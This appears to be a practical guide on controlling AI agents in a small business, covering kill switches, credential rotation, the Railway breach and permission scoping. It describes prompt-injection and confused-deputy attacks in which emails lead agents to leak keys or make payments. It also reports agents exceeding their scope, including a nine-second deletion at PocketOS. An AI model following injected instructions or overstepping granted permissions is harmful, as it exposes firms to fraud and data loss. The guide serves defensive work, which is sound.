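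OpenAI can build a central switch because it controls the computers that run its research models. A small firm that rents an agent depends on the supplier's controls, so before buying, it should ask how quickly the pause button works and whether it also stops tasks in progress.

### Automatic stops

Software can apply some halts automatically. A *spending ceiling* stops an agent once it has spent a set amount of money. A *step limit* ends a task after a set number of actions, and a *time limit* ends it after a set number of minutes. *Loop detection* looks for repetition, such as the same tool call with the same details ten times in a row. Bain recommends that the platform enforce caps on spending, running time and the length of a chain of tool calls, so that the agent doesn't decide for itself when to stop.

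A widely repeated story, retold in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026), shows why these limits are useful. In the story, two of the four agents in a research system passed messages back and forth thousands of times a day. Every health check passed because nothing had crashed, and the loop ran for eleven days until someone opened an invoice for $47,000. The bill averaged about $4,300 a day. An enforced limit of $100 a day would have kept it to $1,100, even if nobody had noticed the loop.

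Hemingway then built a small demonstration agent that calls a simulated paid tool five times a second and never stops on its own. The first remedy combines a limit of 50 steps, which ends the run after about ten seconds, with a "halt" flag that the program checks before every action. The flag is meant to sit outside the agent's process, where the agent can't switch it back. Other experiments add a spending ceiling, a pause until a person approves, and a breaker that stops persistent loops. Hemingway wrote the code with AI help and simulated the costs, so the experiments show how such controls work but not how often they would prevent losses in a business.

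Each limit misses some kinds of harm. Sending 540 wrong emails may cost only pennies, so a spending ceiling wouldn't stop it. A step limit can't prevent a damaging first step, and one set too low will cut off legitimate work. A loop detector that looks for identical calls will miss two agents that reword their messages each time. Limits on the number of emails, bills or payments are often more useful in an office, because they cap the actions that cause the harm. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks, and settings that make an agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a person.

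The firm must also decide what happens if the stopping mechanism breaks. A system that *fails closed* stops the agent when it can't confirm the agent may continue, whereas one that *fails open* lets the agent carry on. OpenAI chose to fail closed, so model output stops if Control Room goes down. The invoice agent should fail closed too, since a few hours without it do little harm.

At a small firm, most of these controls will be settings in the agent product or on the AI supplier's billing page. The office manager should check whether a "limit" stops the agent or only sends an email. If it only sends an email, the agent keeps running until someone notices the email and reaches a person who can stop the agent.

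### Practising the halt

Bain describes an untested way to stop an agent and roll back its work as "not a control; at best, it's a hope". The failure of OpenAI's automatic shutdown in September supports that view. A switch that looks sound can also fail because of a small technical detail. In Hemingway's first example, the halt flag is an environment variable, a setting that a program normally copies when it starts, so changing the original afterwards wouldn't stop the running agent. Hemingway recommends a separate database or flag service for real use, but a firm that copied the example without testing it might discover the problem during an emergency.

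A drill for the invoice agent could take less than two hours:

1. The office manager puts some harmless test invoices in the mailbox, so that the agent is in the middle of a task.
2. The director, as deputy, halts the agent using only the written steps. The office manager doesn't help.
3. They note when the director began and when the last action appears in the accounts system's log.
4. They watch for new activity until the agent's longest-lasting token should have expired, or for an hour if the tokens have no expiry date.
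5. They clear up the test invoices and go through the full restart procedure.

If a bill appears in the fourth step, the halt has missed a process, a sub-agent or a live credential. The drill also shows whether the director can log in to the bank's administration page, which is the kind of thing people often discover too late. The firm should run the drill before the agent goes live, then perhaps twice a year and whenever the software, owner or credentials change.

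### A single off switch or staged narrowing

NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes research and training on the identities of software and machines, argues that a kill switch can cause a second incident when a business depends on the agent. In a hospital or a payments company, an abrupt stop may interrupt a regulated process, lose the context of the work and force staff to recover it by hand. The group favours a "dimmer switch" that removes the agent's powers in stages, for example from full operation to a limited set of tools, then to read-only access, then to no access.

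This requires a checkpoint outside the agent that checks each request against the current rules. A rule change then applies from the next request, while the rest of the process continues. The checkpoint also records which rules were in force at each moment, so investigators can later reconstruct what the agent was allowed to do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a version of this in which unexpected behaviour automatically tightens the agent's permissions.

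Smith (2026), in the opinion piece *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, declares the off switch "dead" and favours containment. That goes too far, because the staged dimmer switch also ends by removing all access, and an organisation that can't do that can't complete the final stage.

Narrowing an agent's permissions also has risks that a full halt avoids. Someone has to judge, under pressure, which powers are still safe. An agent misled by a fraudster may keep reading confidential emails in read-only mode, and it could pass on their contents if it can still reach the web or send a message. Each stage also needs its own settings and drill. NHI Mgmt Group bases its argument on a blog post by Cerbos, which sells software for this kind of permission checking. The group supports its case with reasoning about how businesses work and does not measure whether staged narrowing reduces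 harm.

For most small organisations, a full halt is the better default. NHI Mgmt Group recommends sorting workflows by whether they can tolerate a complete shutdown, and the invoice workflow can. Staged narrowing makes more sense for a business like a veterinary practice whose agent books appointments and takes messages at night. If the agent starts double-booking, the practice could remove its calendar access and let it keep taking messages. But if the agent starts giving strange advice, or nobody knows what is wrong, the practice should halt it completely and send callers to a person or a recorded emergency number.

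The owner should make these choices before an incident and write them in the charter. A workable rule is to narrow an agent's access only when someone knows the cause and can confine it to a particular tool, and otherwise to halt the agent fully. Restoring any removed access should need the same approval as a restart.

A full halt is also less disruptive if the organisation has a fallback. Bain suggests either a simpler rule-based system or a person. The kitchen-fittings firm can go back to entering invoices by hand if the office manager still remembers how and at least one colleague has learned. Entering a morning's invoices by hand during each drill would keep them in practice.

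## Issuing, rotating and revoking credentials

If an agent's credentials work for anyone who has a copy, someone can still use them to do harm after the agent is halted. The kitchen-fittings firm can prevent this quickly if it knows every credential the invoice agent holds and can cancel each one without locking out an employee or breaking another program. This depends largely on how the firm set up the agent's sign-in.

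### Five ways for an agent to sign in

The simplest option is to give the agent the office manager's own username and password. The firm could also give it an API key that other programs already use, or create a *service account*, which belongs to a program rather than a person. With an *OAuth grant*, the office manager clicks "allow" and the system issues tokens to the agent's software, which never sees the password. Some cloud platforms can also give a program running on them proof of its identity. The agent's software presents that proof to an issuing service and receives a token that expires after minutes or hours.

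| Way in | Who appears in the log | How to cancel it | What else stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's login | The person | Change the password and end all open sessions | The person's own access until they sign in again, and anything else that uses the password |
| A shared API key | The name of the key, or whoever created it | Delete the key at the system that issued it | Every program that shares the key |
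| A service account for one agent | The agent | Disable the account | Nothing else |
| An OAuth grant | Usually the person who approved it, sometimes with the application's name | Withdraw the grant in the account's security settings | Everything else the application does for that person |
| Short-lived tokens issued on proof of identity | The agent, if it has its own identity | Tell the issuing service to refuse the agent, then block it or wait for its last token to expire | Nothing else, if no other program shares the identity |

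Giving the agent a manager's login is the worst choice, because it mixes the agent's entries with the manager's. Staff may also turn off two-step sign-in because the agent can't answer a phone prompt, which makes the manager's account less secure.

Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, define an API key as a static credential and note that such keys often give broad, lasting access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged, share between agents or protect poorly. If three programs share a key and one leaks it, the firm has to interrupt all three when it revokes the key.

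A service account avoids this only if a single agent uses it. After the hosting company Railway was attacked in October 2026, it published instructions for customers whose Google Cloud keys might have leaked. According to EconoTimes' *Railway Issues Guidance for Potentially Exposed Google Cloud Keys* (2026), disabling a service account can stop access at once, but it interrupts everything that runs under it. An extra user in the accounts software may cost a monthly fee, which is probably worth paying for an agent that handles payments or suppliers' bank details.

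OAuth grants are convenient, and staff can often approve them without asking anyone, but they can also give attackers a way in. DevOps Daily's *The Vercel April 2026 Security Incident* describes an attack that started at Context.ai, an outside AI tool used by an employee of the web hosting company Vercel. The attack passed through a compromised Google Workspace OAuth application and reached Vercel's internal systems and some of its customers' stored settings.

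### Access tokens and refresh tokens

An OAuth grant often produces two tokens. The agent's software sends the *access token* with every request, and it commonly lasts about an hour. The *refresh token* lasts much longer, sometimes until somebody revokes it. The software sends the refresh token only to the service that issues tokens, to get a new access token.

A supplier can therefore truthfully advertise one-hour tokens while its product stores a credential that lasts for months. An access token stolen on its own stops working when it expires, but a thief who also has the refresh token may be able to keep obtaining new ones. Some services make this harder by requiring a second secret or by replacing the refresh token each time the software uses it.

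To cancel the access, the office manager has to withdraw the grant. Changing the account's password or uninstalling the agent may not do that. Even after the grant is withdrawn, the last access token can keep working until it expires, because some systems check only its signature and expiry date, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. In urgent cases, the firm should also block the agent at the system it acts on.

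### How long a leaked credential works

Suppose a credential with lifetime *L* leaks without anyone noticing, and the leak is equally likely to happen at any point in that lifetime. The thief can then use the credential for *L*/2 on average and for *L* at most. A 90-day key would stay usable for 45 days on average after it leaks, and a one-hour token for 30 minutes.

A shorter lifetime helps less if somebody notices the leak. If the firm cancels the credential a time *D* after the leak, and *D* is shorter than *L*, the average exposure is *D* − *D*²/(2*L*). The second term is the small saving from credentials that expire before the firm acts.

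| Lifetime | Average exposure if nobody notices | Maximum | Average if the firm cancels it a day after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | About 6 months | 1 year | Just under 24 hours |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 23.9 hours |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 23.6 hours |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 12 hours |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 30 minutes |

Replacing keys every month instead of every year greatly shortens the time a leaked key keeps working if nobody discovers the leak, but it makes almost no difference when the firm deals with the leak within a day. In that case, shorter key lifetimes help only if keys expire faster than the firm can react.

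The averages depend on leaks being equally likely at any time, which is doubtful. People often copy a key into an email or a chat on the day they create it, and a key that leaks then is exposed for almost its full lifetime. The calculation is also valid only if the old credential stops working on schedule. If a key has no expiry date and nobody replaces it, there is no limit on how long it can be exposed.

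### Replacing a credential step by step

*Rotation* means replacing a credential with a new one and disabling the old one. For the invoice agent's key to the accounts system, the office manager would go through seven steps:

1. **List where the firm stores and uses the key.** It may be in the agent's settings, a password manager, a script or the outside IT provider's notes. Old support tickets count too. After a breach exposed its support records, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, told customers to treat any token or password they had shared in a ticket as compromised.
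2. **Create the new key** in the accounts system, with the agent's name and the date in its label.
3. **Install it** in every place on the list. Some software reads its credentials only when it starts, so the agent may need a restart.
4. **Test it** by having the agent process a harmless invoice, and check that the accounts system records the new key as the one in use.
5. **Disable the old key.** In a routine rotation, the office manager can wait a day or so first, in case a forgotten program still needs it.
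6. **Confirm that the old key fails** by trying it once.
7. **Check the logs for misuse** while the old key was valid. Warning signs include unfamiliar locations, new users, new keys and changes to suppliers' bank details.

Some systems allow only one key at a time, so creating a new key cuts the agent off until somebody installs it. The office manager should therefore replace the key when no invoices are waiting.

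People often stop after the fourth step because everything appears to work. But creating a key may only add it to the list of keys the accounts system accepts, leaving the old one active. Many systems allow this overlap so that customers can switch keys without interruption. A firm that creates a new key every quarter and never deletes the old ones has five working keys after a year, which is worse than never rotating.

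*Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) gives a worked example of rotating a credential for Prisma Postgres, a hosted database. The customer first generates a new connection string, which is a line of text containing the database's address and password. They put the new string into the application's settings at Railway, redeploy the application so that it picks up the change, and update any other copies, such as those on developers' computers. They delete the old credential only after these steps, identifying it by the last four characters of its password. Finally, they try to connect with the old string to check that it no longer works. When Datta ran the sequence on a test database, the old password failed as soon as the old credential was deleted, and the new one kept working.

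Even a careful customer could miss several details. Prisma's "connection rotate" command can leave the old password working. Deleting a credential doesn't end open sessions, so an intruder who is already connected may stay connected. Prisma's record of recent queries doesn't show which credential was used for each one, so the customer has to look for queries that the application would never make. On the Starter and Pro plans, Prisma keeps backups for only seven days, which leaves little time to discover that somebody has altered the data.

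Datta also points out that changing a key in Railway's settings does not cancel it at the company that issued it. If the key came from OpenAI, the customer has to revoke it in OpenAI's dashboard. Prisma sells hosting that competes with Railway's, and the guide includes instructions for moving to Prisma, but Datta says customers don't need to change hosts to recover.

### The attack on Railway in October 2026

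Railway runs applications for other companies and stores their *environment variables*, the settings that a program reads when it starts. These often include API keys and database passwords. The attack began with an outsider and not with a misbehaving agent, but the stolen keys were of the kind that agents depend on. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, give Railway's own account. The main events, with the publication time of Railway's first disclosure added, were:

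| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, 06:50 | The attacker starts probing the servers that build customers' applications |
| 07:28 | The attacker exploits an unknown flaw in those servers, which gives access to a credential they use |
| 13:58 | Unusual requests trigger an alert to the engineer on call |
| 17:03 | Railway halts builds |
| 17:28 | Railway revokes and replaces the build credential |
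| 21 October, 07:22 | Railway halts builds again |
| 09:24 | Railway finishes expelling the attacker |
| 20:19 | Railway invalidates every user session and token |
| 20:44 | Railway publishes its first disclosure |
| 22 October, 22:49 | Railway has restored builds for all customers |

The build credential stayed valid for ten hours after the break-in, and nobody at Railway knew about the attacker for the first six and a half. A one-hour token would have shortened this exposure only if the attacker couldn't read its replacement from the same server.

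Revoking the credential also came too late to undo what the attacker had done with it. Railway had meant the credential only for build work, but an internal scheduling system also accepted it, and the attacker used that system to read some stored build records. The attacker also copied Railway's source code. According to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000...*, the code revealed a badly configured authentication mechanism, which the attacker used to obtain temporary cloud credentials. These led to the database of customers' encrypted variables and to information on how to decrypt them.

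According to Cooper and colleagues, the attacker obtained and decrypted variables from no more than 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. EconoTimes' *Railway Says Variables in Up to 100,000 Workspaces Could Have Been Exposed* (2026) reports that investigators could not identify which stored values the attacker had recovered. The attacker seems mainly to have wanted keys for AI services, and whoever used the stolen keys ran up about $740,000 in charges. TechRadar reports that Railway promised to cover any losses that AI providers wouldn't refund. One of them, OpenRouter, declined to give refunds, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*.

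Railway could cancel its own sessions and tokens, but not the keys that other companies had issued to its customers. It asked AI providers to revoke the keys they had issued and left the rest to customers. *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026) advised every customer to replace all the variables they kept at Railway, along with any credentials for private registries (stores of packaged software), and to check each service's logs for unusual activity. To follow this advice, a small company with 15 keys at Railway would have had to visit up to 15 services, even though its variables were probably safe.

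The timing made this harder, because the disclosure came almost 31 hours after Railway's first alert and customers could hardly have started sooner. The disclosure also announced that all deployments were paused. As Datta notes, an application picks up a new secret only after a redeploy, but an old secret can be revoked without one. Until Railway restored its service, a customer could therefore revoke a key and break the application, or leave the key working and hope that nobody had stolen it. For a key that can spend money or reach customer data, a day without the application is usually the smaller loss. A firm can prepare for this choice by deciding which of its agents can go without access for a day.

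### Limits of rotation and expiry

The second half of the Railway attack shows why short lifetimes are not enough. The temporary credentials would have expired on their own, but a thief who can obtain new ones may not need the old ones. In that case, the L/2 calculation no longer applies, and the organisation has to cut off the thief's means of getting new credentials.

In a small firm, the equivalent is often an administrator's login or the mailbox that receives password resets. A thief who controls the administrator's login to the accounts system can create a new key after the firm cancels the stolen one. The firm should secure those logins before it replaces the agent's keys, and look for users or keys that the thief may have added.

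Rotation also does not stop an agent from misusing its own access, because the agent receives the new credential. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still have no authority for a particular action. At PocketOS, the agent used a working token to make a deletion that took nine seconds, so even a one-minute token lifetime might not have prevented it.

### Leaks, departures and retirement

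The seven steps suit a scheduled rotation, when the old and new keys can overlap for a day and the agent keeps working. After a leak, the firm should cancel the old credential first, as in a halt after a theft. Datta gives the same advice, even if revoking the credential briefly interrupts the application. The log check matters much more after a leak and should go back to the earliest time the leak could have happened. The firm should also save the logs, since some services delete them after a few weeks.

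A leak at a supplier calls for the same response. Cypress, which makes software-testing tools, had a leak through its analytics supplier, Metabase. Metabase fixed the flaw and ended the active sessions. Cypress then audited its access logs and replaced the database credentials and keys that connected the affected system. It also revoked the GitHub tokens that people used to sign in to its cloud service, which it described as a precaution. A small firm may not have a ready list of what each supplier could reach, which is another reason to record the systems and accounts each agent uses in the agent register.

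When someone leaves, the firm should replace any credentials they could look up and any shared administrator login, since they could use it to create more credentials. It should do this on their last day, even if there is no sign of misuse. Before closing their account, the firm also needs to check for OAuth grants they approved and move any agent that depends on one to a new grant or a service account.

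An agent's retirement needs no replacement credential, so the firm can skip the creating, installing and testing. The office manager would:

- stop the agent's schedule and any running task
- revoke its keys, tokens and OAuth grants at every system that issued one
- disable its accounts, and delete them once the firm no longer needs their history
- remove stored copies from the password manager, scripts and the agent supplier's settings
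- tell any outside IT provider to do the same
- look for failed sign-ins over the following month

A failed sign-in would mean that a forgotten program or a person is still trying to use the agent's access, and a successful one would mean that the office manager had missed a credential. Ending the subscription does not replace these steps, because the accounts system receives no notice when the firm stops paying the agent's supplier.

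### Official advice on fixed schedules

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that each agent have its own identity, with its own keys or certificates. They also recommend replacing static, long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. For high-impact actions, they advise issuing a credential only when the agent needs it. Many organisations replace keys every 90 days, but the guidance sets no fixed interval for agents.

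Kurtz and Krawiecka call the end point of this approach *zero standing privilege*. An agent receives credentials for a particular task and automatically loses them afterwards, so there is nothing to rotate and little to steal from an idle agent. Security then depends on protecting whatever issues the credentials, as it did at Railway.

The US government is still some way from issuing more detailed advice. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked for comments on how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, among other things. They proposed a project to show how existing standards could help access systems distinguish agents from people and link each logged action to the agent that took it. One candidate standard, SPIFFE, gives running programs identities that they can prove cryptographically. Another, SCIM, automatically creates, updates and removes identities across several systems,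 which could be useful when an agent is retired.

The project belongs to the NCCoE, the cybersecurity centre of the US standards agency, NIST. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper had "AI". The centre has published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, but it is still asking for feedback and will release material on a rolling basis. Its planned practice guide is meant for larger organisations, since Booth and colleagues chose to focus on enterprise uses.

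A twelve-person firm can follow the official advice only as far as its suppliers allow. If the accounts system offers tokens that expire, the firm should choose them. If it offers only a permanent key, replacing it on a fixed schedule is a reasonable fallback, and twice a year is probably enough for most agents. The firm could do this on the same day as the halt drill. Regular replacement limits how long someone can use a key that leaked unnoticed, and it gives the office manager practice at replacing the key before an attack makes it urgent.

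### Password managers and secret stores

A small firm can run most of this from a password manager that it already has. Each agent credential gets its own entry in a shared vault that only the owner, the deputy and perhaps the IT provider can open. The entry should include:

- the agent's name and the system that issued the credential
- the date of creation and any expiry date
- every place where somebody has installed it
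- the address of the page where the firm can revoke it

The third item saves the most time because it reduces the first step of a rotation to a quick check. A calendar reminder can cover the expiry date. The password manager only stores the credential, so deleting the entry or typing a new password into it changes nothing at the bank or in the accounts system.

A firm that runs its own agent on a cloud service can use the cloud provider's secret store instead. The agent's software fetches the key when it needs it, so nobody has to paste the key into code or settings. The office manager, or more likely the IT provider, can replace the key in one place, and the store may be able to record who has read it. Some stores can also rotate certain kinds of credential automatically, but the firm should still test that the old credential no longer works.

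Either tool gathers valuable secrets in one place. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners make the same point about agents, which often hold API keys alongside other sensitive data. Railway's customers kept their secrets with a specialist company that encrypted them, but the attacker still decrypted some. The firm should protect the vault or store with two-step sign-in and keep a separate list of its contents that leaves out the secrets themselves. If the store leaks or goes offline, the office manager can use the list to see which services to visit.

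Credentials shouldn't appear in the input to the agent's model, since only the surrounding software needs them. If the office manager pastes the key into the agent's instructions, a fraudulent email could cause the model to include the key in a reply.

A thief who steals the key an agent uses to call an AI model can spend the firm's money even without access to its accounts or mailbox. A spending limit at the AI provider reduces the loss before the firm discovers the leak. Datta cites a developer affected by the Railway incident who said that a $50 cap had contained the unexpected charges.

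## Setting and re-scoping permissions

Replacing the invoice agent's key does not change what the agent may do. If the agent can edit suppliers' bank details in the accounts system with the old key, it can probably do so with the new one. Railway's build credential also gave access to more than build work. The kitchen-fittings firm therefore has to decide what the agent may do in each system and re-scope those permissions, usually by narrowing them, as the work changes.

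### The parts of a permission

A permission such as "the agent can use the accounts system" is too vague to enforce or review. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise limiting access to the exact resources, operations and timeframes that an agent needs. It is also worth recording whether the permission covers the live system or a test copy, and any limits on values, such as the recipient, amount or type of record. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) explains that a network rule that lets an agent reach a payments service doesn't determine which payments the agent may make.

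An office manager in a hurry might grant these permissions:

| System | Operation | Resource | Environment | Limits on values | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Read, send, delete | The manager's whole mailbox | Live | None | No end date |
| Accounts | Everything an administrator can do | All records | Live and test | None | No end date |
| Bank | Prepare and release payments | All accounts | Live | None | No end date |

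The agent would work perfectly well with them, so nobody would have an obvious reason to change them. A narrower version covers the same job:

| System | Operation | Resource | Environment | Limits on values | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Read | Invoice mailbox | Live | None | Until the next review |
| Accounts | Read | Supplier records | Live | Names and payment terms only | Until the next review |
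| Accounts | Create drafts | Bills | Live | Existing suppliers, up to £5,000 | Until the next review |
| Bank | Prepare payments | One current account | Live | Saved payees, up to £5,000 each | Until the next review |

The office manager handles new suppliers and larger bills by hand. The second row also limits what data the model receives. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a separate level of least privilege, in which a system can hide sensitive fields before it returns a record. If the record leaves out a supplier's bank details, the agent can't leak them from that record, although it may still receive them on an invoice.

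Few office products can enforce every limit in such a table. The firm should mark each limit that exists only in the agent's written instructions, because a fraudulent email could cause the agent to ignore it.

### Three starting patterns

A new agent can start with one of three patterns. With *read only*, it looks things up and reports, for example by listing the invoices due this week. With *prepare for approval*, it creates drafts that a person completes, as the invoice agent does. With *act alone on standard cases*, it finishes the job itself when a case meets a written definition, and passes everything else to a person. Software should be able to check that definition, so it could require a known supplier, a matching purchase order and a total under £500, but not that an invoice "looks routine".

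The firm can give an agent more freedom in steps, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise restricting it again after failures. The same agent can have different levels of freedom for different tasks, and many agents never need to act alone.

A clean record is weaker evidence for expanding an agent's permissions than it seems. If the office manager finds no errors in *n* drafts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. After 200 correct drafts, that upper limit is 1.5%, or about one wrong bill a month for a firm that receives 60 invoices monthly. The estimate also assumes that future invoices will resemble past ones, which won't be true of a new kind of fraud.

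### Which actions need an approval gate

Two questions settle most cases: how much harm could the action do, and how easily could the firm undo it?

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Low impact** | The agent acts alone: create a draft bill | The agent acts within a limit, and someone checks a sample: confirm receipt to a supplier |
| **High impact** | A person approves, or checks the same day: recode a month of bills | A person approves each one, or the system refuses: release a payment, delete records |

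The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use the same two tests and add a third, likelihood. They also say that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, and that requests to delete logs should require a person's approval. If the agent could choose which of its actions needed approval, someone who misled it could also persuade it to skip approval.

Surapani and colleagues warn that too many confirmation requests can lead people to approve actions without reading them, or to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions that remove the approval step. There is also commercial pressure to reduce approvals. In *Buyers Want AI That Acts*, a study of 118 buyers by the software marketplace G2, 67% required human approval before AI acted, and 75% reported friction from approvals that involved several layers or separate teams. G2 recommends authorising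 low-risk actions in advance.

The objection is a good reason to have fewer gates, but not to remove the one on payments. Suppose the firm's 60 monthly invoices each involve five actions. If every action needs approval, the director gets 300 requests and, at five seconds each, spends 25 minutes on them. If only payments need approval, the director gets 60 requests and can spend 30 seconds on each, long enough to compare the payment with the invoice, for a total of 30 minutes.

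Actions that the firm never wants don't need an approval gate, because the system can refuse them automatically. In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) cites a protocol by Chen that let agents carry out 79.5% of actions alone, blocked 14.4%, and sent 6.1% to a person.

Surapani and colleagues want each approval request to show the operation, its values and the content that prompted it, and to let the reviewer edit or narrow the action as well as refuse it. For a payment, the director should see the supplier, the amount, the original invoice and a warning if the bank details have changed. To check that people are still reading the requests, the office manager could occasionally add a harmless mistake to the batch, such as a £1 transfer to the firm's own savings account labelled as a supplier payment.

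### Re-scoping step by step

Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that this is because defining what a new agent should do is hard and nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow. Fixed triggers for re-scoping permissions help because they don't depend on anyone finding spare time.

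A new tool, a new model, a changed task, an incident or a new owner should each trigger a review of an agent's permissions. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email, files or payments without any change to its code. A new model may use the same tools differently, so tests of the old model are less reliable evidence of how the new one will behave. Tallam adds that permissions become outdated even without an attacker, for instance when people change teams.

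The office manager can then work through seven steps:

1. **Name the trigger.** Write down what changed and when. If nothing has changed for six months, the date is reason enough.
2. **List the permissions granted.** Take them from each system's administration page. The charter shows only what the firm intended.
3. **List the permissions used.** Take them from the systems' logs over a fixed period.
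4. **Decide on each difference.** Remove the permission, keep it with a written reason, or replace it with a temporary grant.
5. **Remove the surplus.** Change one system at a time, so that the cause of any fault is obvious.
6. **Test both ways.** A normal invoice should go through, and a forbidden action should fail.
7. **Record the change.** Note who made it, why, and how to reverse it, then update the charter.

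The sixth step can be confusing. Levelbrook's *The Agent Can Deploy. Credentials Were the Hard Part* (2026) describes one engineer's coding agent, which publishes websites through Cloudflare. When the agent used a properly narrowed token, publishing failed with an error about listing accounts. The token lacked that permission but didn't need it. The engineer only had to tell the software which account to use. Someone in a hurry might have restored the broad token instead.

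Queued actions also need checking when an agent's permissions change. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes numbering each version of an agent's authority. If the agent places an order under version 41 and its limits shrink before the order goes out, the system rejects the order and requires fresh approval under version 42. Shajari tested this only in simulated trading. The kitchen-fittings firm can do something similar by checking scheduled payments and waiting drafts after it narrows a permission. Permissions narrowed during an incident should get the same review afterwards, before the change becomes permanent by default.

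### Nine of forty operations

Suppose the agent's role in the accounts system permits 40 operations and, according to the log, the agent used 9 of them in the past 60 days. The office manager should review both the used and unused operations before deleting the 31 unused ones from the role.

| Operations | Number | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Used and in the charter, such as creating draft bills | 8 | Keep |
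| Used but not in the charter: editing supplier records | 1 | Remove, and find out why the agent used it |
| Unused and unnecessary, such as payroll and user management | 29 | Remove |
| Unused but needed at year end: exporting the year's bills and drafting adjustments | 2 | Remove, and grant again when needed |

The agent ends up with 8 permanent permissions instead of 40. The edits to supplier records may be the most important finding, because a rule of keeping every permission the agent used would have kept one it should never have had.

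A 60-day log also misses rare work. A task that occurs once a year has a 60/365 chance, or about 16%, of falling within a randomly chosen 60-day period. A quarterly task has about a 66% chance, so the log would miss it in about one review out of three. The office manager should ask the firm's accountant which tasks come up only at certain times of year, or use a log that covers at least 12 months.

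At year end, the director gives the agent permission to perform the two operations for five days, limited to that year's bills and to the firm's own folder. If the accounts system can't set an end date, the fallback is a calendar reminder to revoke the permission. On the sixth day, the office manager tries the export from the agent's account to confirm that it fails.

A limit on the number of uses is tighter than a time limit. Tallam cites work by Parakhin showing that, under a time limit, the possible number of unauthorised actions grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the time allowed. An agent that makes ten requests a minute could make 72,000 under a five-day limit, whereas a single-use grant would allow only one export. Few office products are likely to offer use limits. For a ten-minute job once a year, the office manager could also do the export by hand.

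It is easier to start narrow and add permissions than to start broad and remove them, because a missing permission causes an error that somebody notices and a surplus one doesn't. Oswal and Cadeddu's system denies any action that the customer hasn't defined and lists the attempt, so that an operator can decide whether to allow it. The list has one row per type of action, because an agent may otherwise flood it by retrying a refused action.

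### Who can see what their agents do

Comparing the permissions an agent has with those it uses requires a log of its actions, and many organisations seem to lack a complete one. In a survey that Zorz reported in October 2026, 84% of respondents claimed they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took. The survey also found that 70% now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier.

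Illumio published the research, which drew on 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets, according to *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026). Illumio sells software that restricts connections inside networks, so it benefits if companies worry about agents with too much access. The 70% figure also doesn't show how much authority organisations have handed over. An organisation would count if it had handed over one minor decision, even if it still required sign-off for everything important.

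Most respondents agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet only 25% chose defining an agent's permitted actions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. About a quarter had seen AI access data it shouldn't have.

Other security vendors have reported similar findings. *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report by Palo Alto Networks. A survey for Cequence found that 94% of IT and security leaders were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, while 33% provisioned agents with least privilege. TechInformed reports that the survey's 202 respondents all worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and that 65% reported an agent acting outside its intended scope or authorised access.

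These surveys offer little evidence about a twelve-person firm. With one agent and three systems, the office manager may be able to read the whole log in an hour if the systems record what each user does. Some systems record what a user changes but not what they read, so the firm should check what its own systems record before relying on the logs.

### The confused deputy

An agent with correctly set permissions can still use them on behalf of someone who lacks them. Suppose a showroom assistant isn't allowed to enter bills, but emails the invoice mailbox and asks the agent to enter one for a friend's company. The accounts system receives the request from the invoice agent, which is allowed to create drafts, and accepts it. Security specialists call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone with few privileges gets a trusted program to do what they couldn't do themselves.

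Relying on the model to notice attacks is risky. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on 500 attack cases each in two kinds of agent. Carefully crafted attacks succeeded in an average of 90.55% of cases in one set-up and 79.05% in the other. More capable models tended to be more vulnerable because they were better at following complex instructions. Newer models may resist these attacks better, but the success rates would have to fall a long way before the model could be relied on.

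A better defence is to check the rights of the person behind the request as well as the agent's. When an employee instructs an agent through a chat window, the agent should be able to do only what both of them are allowed to do. This doesn't work for email from outsiders, who have no rights in the firm's systems. Surapani and colleagues suggest that an agent that has read untrusted content should lose its right to make changes in that session until it is authorised again.

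The firm could split the invoice agent's work between two programs. The first is an agent that reads the email and returns only a supplier from a fixed list, an invoice number, a date and an amount. The second never sees the email and creates the draft bill from those fields. A false amount can still get through, but an instruction to change bank details can't, because the first agent's output has no field for them.

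### Sub-agents and an agent's own permissions

The problem gets worse when an agent passes work to other agents. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The main agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the original task was read-only. The sub-agent has a valid credential for payments, and the payment service cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

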